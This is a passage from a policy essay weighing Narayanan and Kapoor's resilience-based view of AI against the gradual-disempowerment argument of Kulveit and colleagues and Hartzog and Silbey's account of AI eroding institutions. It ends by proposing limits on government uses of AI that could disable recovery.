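Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this premise. Most of the policies in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, such as building technical expertise in government and requiring companies to report harmful incidents, need a legislature or an agency to act.

The best reply is that resilience doesn't require every institution to be working at once. Narayanan and Kapoor favour "polycentric" regulation, in which several regulators share the work and ideally compete, and they want the people closest to AI's use to control it. Email providers, for example, can filter fraudulent messages even if Congress is deadlocked.

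That works for harms that private bodies can fix, such as a browser flaw that a software company can repair. But a company can't reinstate a dismissed judge, so when courts, elections or regulators are damaged, recovery depends on whichever other public institutions still function.

### Gradual disempowerment

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI can weaken institutions. Their list of systemic risks includes mass surveillance, support for authoritarian rule, the erosion of social trust, and the decline of the press and of democracy. They think AI amplifies existing instabilities, and they expect the resulting harms to be extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so it doesn't address coups that rely on automated forces.

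In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on human work. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence even if no AI system seeks power and no dramatic breakthrough occurs.

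Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of US output and consumer spending for about 70%. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to adopt AI, and they expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would speed up the shift to AI.

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and interpret the law. Suppose a government takes in 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on people's work, and a general strike would halve those taxes. Holding out would cost the government 30, so it has reason to accept any demand that costs less than that. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people's work brings in only 10, the same strike would cost the government 5, so citizens would still have the right to strike but would gain much less by using it.

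Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideologies that ruined the communities adopting them tended to die out with those communities, which limited their harm. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. People slowly learned to recognize spam, but AI systems could also produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while losing influence. The harm would be hard to notice because economic growth and public services could both look excellent. In the extreme version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use.

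The closest evidence comes from "rentier states", which depend on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government suddenly stops depending on taxpayers. But Norway's oil did not replace its voters, soldiers and civil servants, and the state still taxes their work, so the comparison tests only part of the argument. Nobody has yet observed the rest.

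### Why economy, culture and state may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state will restrain a harmful economy, or that a healthy culture will restrain a harmful state, because the connections that let one system correct another can also spread damage. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

A rescue can also move the problem somewhere else.

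| Attempted correction | How it could backfire |
|---|---|
| The state redistributes wealth that AI creates | Citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes |
| The state regulates AI's influence on culture | Officials gain power over what citizens read and hear |
| Citizens get more direct power over the state | Manipulated public opinion has more effect on government |

Kulveit and colleagues add that similar incentives act on all three systems. Companies want fewer rules, governments want the economic and military benefits of AI, and people who enjoy AI companions want less stigma around them. The systems could therefore weaken together, leaving none strong enough to help restore the others.

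The tobacco case also supports a more hopeful view. Researchers, courts and legislatures eventually cut smoking sharply in many countries, although the industry had influenced policy and culture for decades. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people made all of these changes, and that governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers. Their argument is strongest for a future in which AI has replaced most human work, and much weaker for the next few years.

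### How AI might wear down institutions from within

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) describes damage that doesn't depend on mass unemployment. The two law professors argue, for three reasons, that AI harms universities, courts and the press even when people use it as its designers intended.

AI undermines expertise because staff get less practice when a system gives them the right answer, and they pass less knowledge on to their successors. Somebody also has to find and correct the system's mistakes. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, said that the agency's AI assistant invented studies.

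AI also cuts decision-making short. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office demanding $100,000 because its AI system found unpaid taxes, although no official can explain how it found them. The taxpayer can't contest reasons that nobody knows, and the officials have no occasion to ask whether the rule is sensible. People inside an institution can also refuse to go along with it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm.

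Finally, AI isolates people from colleagues whose disagreement they need. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients thought less of the sender's ability, and 42% found the sender less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey think AI can recombine existing ideas but rarely produces original ones, yet in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. That weakens their claim that institutions will stagnate because AI can only draw on the past. This progress doesn't help the taxpayer, though, and officials have more reason to defer to a more capable system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI.

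In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to measure AI against institutions as they ought to be. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Calling a harm self-entrenching also requires a comparison with what would happen without AI. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were already fragile, but they don't measure how much of the decline AI has caused.

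Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal site Jotwell, compares AI to an accelerant on a house that is already burning. He thinks institutions lost authority partly because their own leaders stopped defending it. He also thinks the papers disagree about method, since Perlman weighs harms against benefits while Hartzog and Silbey put precaution first because they consider the possible loss so severe.

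The evidence supports the claim that AI can weaken institutions, which is all the objection requires at this point. Hartzog and Silbey make a much stronger claim, that AI is a "death sentence" for institutions. Some uses of AI help institutions notice harm, as when reporters use it to search satellite images, and nobody has yet measured whether such gains outweigh the losses.

### Whether slow diffusion leaves time for repair

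Narayanan and Kapoor rely most heavily on the argument that AI will take time to spread. They distinguish a product's release from its diffusion, which happens when people and organizations change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the models were released.

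More recent evidence on jobs partly supports the normal-technology view. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of American workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Governments still depend on people's work, so the main mechanism described in *Gradual Disempowerment* has not advanced far.

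AI has spread much faster inside the companies that build it. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This bears on a disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI systems start to improve themselves, because progress could then leave institutions very little time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments.

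The Anthropic figure doesn't refute that reply, since AI can transform laboratories long before government ministries. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, and they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. The rapid rise in AI's share of research makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

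Institutions that check other people's work are already under pressure. The public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for earlier editions. The organizers had seen that AI made it easier to write papers without understanding them, so they limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. This is a small example of resilience, although it is too early to say whether the rules will work.

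Software security is a less encouraging case. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, important but insufficient. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a review of Anthropic's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others reported to the software's maintainers. AI had made flaws much easier to find, but people had not yet acted on most of them.

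Slow diffusion through the economy is also weak evidence of how quickly a government can damage its own institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but is far more worried about misuse. Similarly, an official who wants to weaken oversight may need only one agency to adopt AI. Hartzog and Silbey report that the US Department of Government Efficiency used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had kept separate to protect privacy.

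Slow institutions are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They point out in their guide that American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology. Institutions that take decades to adopt a useful technology may also take decades to repair the damage from a harmful one.

A model with invented numbers shows when slow damage is still dangerous. Suppose an institution's capacity falls at a continuous rate of 5% a year until somebody completes a repair, and the repair takes five years of the institution's full-strength effort. If people notice when capacity has fallen to 80%, after about four and a half years, they finish the repair in another seven and a half. If they notice only when capacity has fallen to 20%, after 32 years, they never finish, because the institution can supply only four more years' worth of full-strength effort (0.2/0.05). If capacity falls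 at 20% a year instead, they can't finish even if they notice at 80%, because the remaining effort is again only four years' worth (0.8/0.2).

Slow diffusion is therefore a good answer only if people notice the damage early. They might notice when an AI system makes absurd decisions about benefits, but they are less likely to if services improve while officials gradually lose the ability to question the system.

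### How nonproliferation could entrench power

Restricting access to AI could create self-entrenching harms of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would leave a few companies in control of the market, and that flaws in one widely used model would then affect everything built on it. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires, so outsiders would be less able to notice problems.

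In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about government intervention. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect AI restrictions to escalate because knowledge keeps spreading. A government that begins by licensing the most powerful models might go on to restrict downloadable models, ordinary access to commercial ones, and even researchers' movements. The next powerful technology would then prompt the same demands, until emergency powers became permanent.

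The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about lasting growth in federal surveillance. But after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making instructions online, and the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The restrictions on encryption also ended. In both cases, legislatures or courts remained independent enough to limit the new powers. Nonproliferation is therefore most likely to become entrenched where such institutions are already weak, and resilience also works worst there.

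Kapoor and Narayanan's warning applies mainly to a system that tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. They regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

Such a system would also do little against gradual disempowerment, because a few licensed companies could replace human workers as easily as many unlicensed ones. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and speeding up democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be temporary, because companies have more reason to evade limits that cost them more money, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

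Given the failings of nonproliferation, people who raise the entrenchment objection can't simply assume that central control of AI would protect institutions better than resilience would. Those failings don't prove that resilience works, though, since both strategies could fail against the same harm.

### What weak American policymaking concedes

In slides for a lecture on the 2025 essay, Narayanan wrote that "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks, but that there was still work to do. Kapoor and Narayanan are less optimistic in the 2026 essay. They write that American resilience policies have been underwhelming, and that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

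Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a condition for their strategy is not yet in place in the United States, but they do not concede the whole objection. They attribute the problem to accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. Both predate today's AI, so they are not evidence that AI has damaged the government's ability to respond. They also think the country needs better policymaking whatever happens with AI.

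Still, the admission makes it hard to treat resilience as a defence that is ready for use. If Congress cannot pass measures that nearly everyone in the debate supports, it may also fail to repair an agency that AI has weakened. Presidents will then be tempted to act alone, as Kapoor and Narayanan observe. A weak legislature can therefore lead to the concentration of power they want to avoid.

Removing veto points is a risky remedy. The procedures that stop Congress from funding better cyber defences can also stop a president's party from dismantling the courts. Hungary's Fidesz government met few such obstacles in 2010 and rewrote the constitution within two years. A government could safely gain capacity by hiring technical experts or speeding up routine permits, but weakening judicial review would make recovery less likely.

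### Three possible answers

Defenders of the normal-technology view could say that the harm is slow enough to leave time for repair. They would have to show this for institutions, since employment can stay stable while a police force or a benefits office changes quickly. They would also have to show that people notice the damage early and that reform is faster than the damage. The evidence on jobs is relevant to the speed of change, but not to whether people notice the damage early or how quickly reform happens.

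Another answer is that institutions are robust. Some democracies have recovered from serious decline, and Hungarian voters removed a government that controlled most of the media. But the Hungarian recovery relied on officials who accepted the result, volunteers who campaigned and reporters who could still publish. Defenders would have to show that institutions remain as robust after AI has taken over much of the work these people do, and answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument that the economy, culture and the state may weaken together. Nobody can test this fully yet, but researchers could study offices that have already automated many decisions and record how often people still overturn wrong ones.

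The most promising answer is to rely on resilience for most harms and reserve prevention for those that would disable recovery. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they reject nonproliferation only "with limited exceptions" and say that precaution needs a stronger justification but do not rule it out. In their guide, they also regret not making clearer in the original essay that resilience has an important role against diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. That correction widens the use of resilience but leaves open what to do when a diffuse risk damages resilience itself. Another review on Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

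Prevention of this kind could restrict how governments use AI without limiting who may build it. A law could require human officers to approve arrests, guarantee that a person can explain and reverse any benefits decision, or forbid using AI to monitor judges and journalists. These rules would be precautionary, but the burden would fall on the officials who could abuse the technology. A legislature could pass them in the normal way, and they would meet only one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria for an extraordinary intervention.

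Defenders of this answer would have to show that people can identify self-entrenching harms before they happen. Almost any group can claim that a policy it dislikes threatens democracy, and defining these harms broadly would bring back the sweeping restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The recoverability test narrows the category. An inaccurate chatbot in a tax office passes the test if taxpayers can appeal to someone with the knowledge and authority to overrule it, while a police force that will carry out any order from one leader probably fails.

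They would also have to show that the limits would hold. A requirement for human approval achieves little if an officer approves hundreds of decisions an hour without reading them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that people who must review every AI decision often end up approving them automatically. Courts and outsiders would need access to records of how often officials overrule the system. Legislatures would do best to pass such limits while governments still depend on human police and civil servants, because a government that has replaced them has less reason to accept any limit.
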